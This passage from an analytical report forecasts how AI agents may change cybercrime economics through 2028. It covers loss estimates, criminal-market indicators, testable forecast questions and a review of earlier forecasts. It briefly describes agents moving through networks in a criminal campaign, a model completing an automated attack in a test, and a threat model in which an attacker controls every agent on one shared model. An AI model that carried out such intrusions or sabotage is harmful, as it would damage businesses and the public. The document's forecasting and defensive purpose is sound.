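The tripling is an acknowledged guess. If the worst incident were the only one that cost anything, the total would be about $60 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks that an affected business reports each year were as costly as the worst, the total would be about $1.2 trillion. The survey's cost data cover fewer than 80 large businesses. The Jaguar Land Rover attack alone would add about $1,750 per British business, more than twice the survey's average, although some of that damage was probably lost production, which the estimate excludes.

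The estimate of individuals' losses may be too low. The American survey covered six kinds of crime, and Lukosiute and colleagues divide its losses by 30% to account for the rest. But in their table, those six crimes made up only 14% of the total by 2024. Using 14% would raise individuals' losses to about $440 billion and the overall total to about $740 billion, which is still inside their interval.

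If agents increased the damage by a fifth, they would add about $100 billion a year. The confidence interval is $900 billion wide, so the increase would be too small to detect in the totals. Lukosiute and colleagues recommend watching more specific signs instead, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion on criminal forums and changes in whom fraud operations hire.

### Signs that the forecast is right or wrong

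Prices and payments inside criminal markets are easier to observe than total damage. The readings below come from evidence given earlier, and the last two columns are inference.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Would support the forecast | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of stolen AI access, as a share of list price | About 5–30% | Stays low while sales grow | Approaches list price, or sellers disappear as criminals switch to open models |
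| Average price of corporate access | $439 | Ordinary access gets cheaper while exclusive access holds its price | Ordinary access gets dearer even as more comes on sale |
| Payments to access brokers | At least $14 million in 2025 | Grow more slowly than attacks | Grow faster than attacks |
| Share of incidents with agents | No reliable figure | Rises, while people still handle the cash-out | Stays very small, or agents complete the cash-out too |
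| Affiliates' share of ransoms | Often about 80% | Fewer ransoms are split at all | Gangs and affiliates keep splitting most ransoms on similar terms |

Payments to brokers also give early warning of attacks. In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, Chainalysis finds that spikes in brokers' income typically come about 30 days before increases in ransom payments and in the number of victims named on leak sites. This pattern helps predict next month's attacks but is little help in predicting those of 2028. If ransomware crews start using agents to break in themselves, brokers' income should become a worse predictor of ransoms, so a weaker 30-day pattern would support the forecast.

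A change in the affiliates' 80% share would show who is gaining from agents. A rise would suggest that gangs have less to offer affiliates, and a fall would suggest that skilled affiliates have become easier to replace.

The share of incidents involving agents matters most and is the hardest to measure. In Transmit Security's *How Much More Fraud and Cybercrime Will AI Agents Actually Create?*, chief executive Mickey Boodaei proposes counting an attack only if an agent completed a meaningful series of actions, or if the campaign could not have run at the same scale without agents. This excludes cases such as a scam email that a chatbot corrected. Even with that definition, an investigator often can't tell an agent from a person following a script. AI companies can see more, but not everything. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*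 points out that Anthropic can observe misuse of only its own models, and that skilled attackers may avoid them for that reason.

### Three questions with answers

The questions below turn three of the earlier forecasts into tests. The thresholds and probabilities are inferences.

| Forecast | Question | Source and deadline | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access gets cheaper | Will the average price of access be below $300 in the first quarter of 2028? | Chainalysis, by 30 June 2028 | 65% |
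| Gangs and affiliates merge into small crews | Will attackers without a gang average at least 10% of cases over the four quarters of 2028? | Coveware, by 31 March 2029 | 55% |
| Launderers grow | Will the first estimate of cryptocurrency laundering in 2027 exceed $100 billion? | Chainalysis, by 30 June 2028 | 80% |

The price of access fell by about a third a year between early 2023 and early 2026. At that rate it would reach about $200 in early 2028, so the $300 threshold allows for a slower decline. The laundering question tests only the amount laundered, because nobody publishes launderers' fees.

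The third question specifies the first estimate because Chainalysis revises its totals as it finds more payments. For example, its first estimate of ransoms paid in 2025 was 8% below the revised figure for 2024 but about 1% above the first estimate for 2024.

A question should also be void if the publisher changes what it counts, as Rapid7 did when it added two forums to its sample of access prices.

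Two of the three answers depend on Chainalysis, so an error in its methods could affect both. Official figures would be a useful check, but they come out late and are incomplete. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime unit did not publish its 2024 ransomware figures until late 2025, and they cover only reported cases.

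Three questions are too few to show whether the forecast's probabilities are accurate. Even if all three probabilities are exactly right and the outcomes are independent, there is only about a 29% chance that the more likely outcome happens on every question. One miss would therefore be weak evidence against the forecast, though a miss on laundering would be stronger evidence than a miss on small crews.

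### What others forecast, and what happened

Official bodies mostly forecast the direction of change. Europol's 2024 assessment, quoted by Lukosiute and colleagues, warned that AI could improve "criminal methods and scripts", but gave no date or amount that could be checked. Britain's NCSC, however, gives dates and uses words such as "likely", which stand for probability ranges on a standard government scale.

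The NCSC mainly forecasts that attackers will use old methods faster by 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the agency expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by then. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports a forecast that AI-powered ransomware will hit British infrastructure by the same year. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals, which fits the view that criminals will keep the same trades but need fewer technical specialists.

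Boodaei gives numbers. He compares the end of 2028 with a world in which agents had stayed at their 2025 level:

| Activity | Increase Boodaei attributes to agents |
|---|---|
| Fraud attempts in the most exposed channels | 3 to 10 times as many |
| Successful frauds | 20–60% |
| Fraud losses | 15–50% |
| Successful break-ins | 10–30% |
| Severe incidents in which an agent was decisive | 5–15% |

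If the first two rows cover the same frauds, the success rate per attempt would fall by about half to nine-tenths. Ransomware moved in a similar direction in 2025, when gangs claimed many more victims but earned less from each. Boodaei's company sells protection against fraud, so he has a reason to predict a lot of it, although his ranges are modest by the industry's standards. Nobody will be able to check them directly, because that would require data from a world in which agents had not improved.

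Earlier forecasts have a mixed record. The verdicts in this table are inference.

| Forecast or trend estimate | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024: AI will increase attacks within two years and probably add to ransomware | Claimed ransomware attacks rose, but AI's contribution is unproven |
| NCSC, May 2025: skilled criminals will adapt AI tools made for security testing and offer them as a service | Half right: criminals used such tools, but mostly got them free |
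| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely up to 2027 | Still true of known crimes, but models have done it in a test |
| AISI, November 2025: the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every eight months | Too slow |
| Trend Micro, November 2025: cybercrime will become fully automated during 2026 | Too fast |

The first row comes from the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which also forecast that AI would give attackers little or no help in moving through a network. Within months of the end of the two-year period it covered, agents were moving through networks in the campaign against online retailers.

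The next two items come from NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. On the government's scale, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25–35%, so a fully automated criminal attack next year would not by itself prove the forecast unreasonable. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra had no active defenders, so it is debatable whether the attack was "advanced".

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the agency's estimate quickly became outdated. By February 2026 the agency had shortened its estimated doubling time from eight months to 4.7, and two later models then exceeded both trends. That revision raises the growth expected over a year from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times.

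Forecasters thus underestimated how fast models would improve, while at least one security company overestimated how fast criminals would reorganize. The forecast that specialists will survive through 2028 depends on criminals continuing to adapt more slowly than models improve, which may not happen. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC warning of a sharp rise in attacks within months, although experts had not yet seen exploitation grow as fast as the number of flaws found. If criminals catch up suddenly, one-person operations could spread sooner than forecast.

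### Attacks meant to do harm

Even a forecast that passes every test above may be of little use in predicting the worst possible attack. Nagaraj and Lee argue that most past incidents come from people who wanted money, so those incidents are a poor guide to the behavior of saboteurs, who have more reason to attack a model that thousands of organizations share.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a saboteur has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage through a shared model. In every other year, profit-seekers cause at most $10 billion. The worst 1% of years then consist entirely of sabotage, and their average loss is $100 billion, however much or little ordinary criminals do. Over the worst 5% of years, the average is at most

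(2 × $100 billion + 3 × $10 billion) / 5 = $46 billion

Halving the damage from ordinary crime would lower that maximum only to $43 billion.

A long record without such an attack would offer little reassurance. If the chance of one were 2% a year, there would still be about a 67% chance of seeing none in 20 years. Nagaraj and Lee's point applies even when data are plentiful. Ten thousand more ransomware cases would improve estimates of what profit-seekers do, but they would be almost no help in predicting a saboteur with different aims.

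The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that profit-seekers never cause as much harm as saboteurs. Criminals can do far more damage than they earn, as in the attack on Jaguar Land Rover. Lukosiute and colleagues cite estimates of up to $10 billion for the cost of the WannaCry worm. At least one destructive attack has also spread widely, the NotPetya malware of 2017, which Nagaraj and Lee themselves mention. Past incidents therefore offer some guidance on large losses, but not enough to estimate the probability of the largest.

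A forecast based on criminal markets can still help us estimate what saboteurs could do. State-linked groups already buy from criminals, so cheaper access and better hacking agents would lower their costs too. But we cannot infer a buyer's intent from market prices, and one purchase for sabotage would go unnoticed among thousands made for profit.

Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend that supervisors test institutions against imagined disasters instead of relying on past losses. Supervisors could apply this to agents by assuming that an attacker controls every agent on one model and uses each agent's most destructive permission, whether or not anyone could profit from it.
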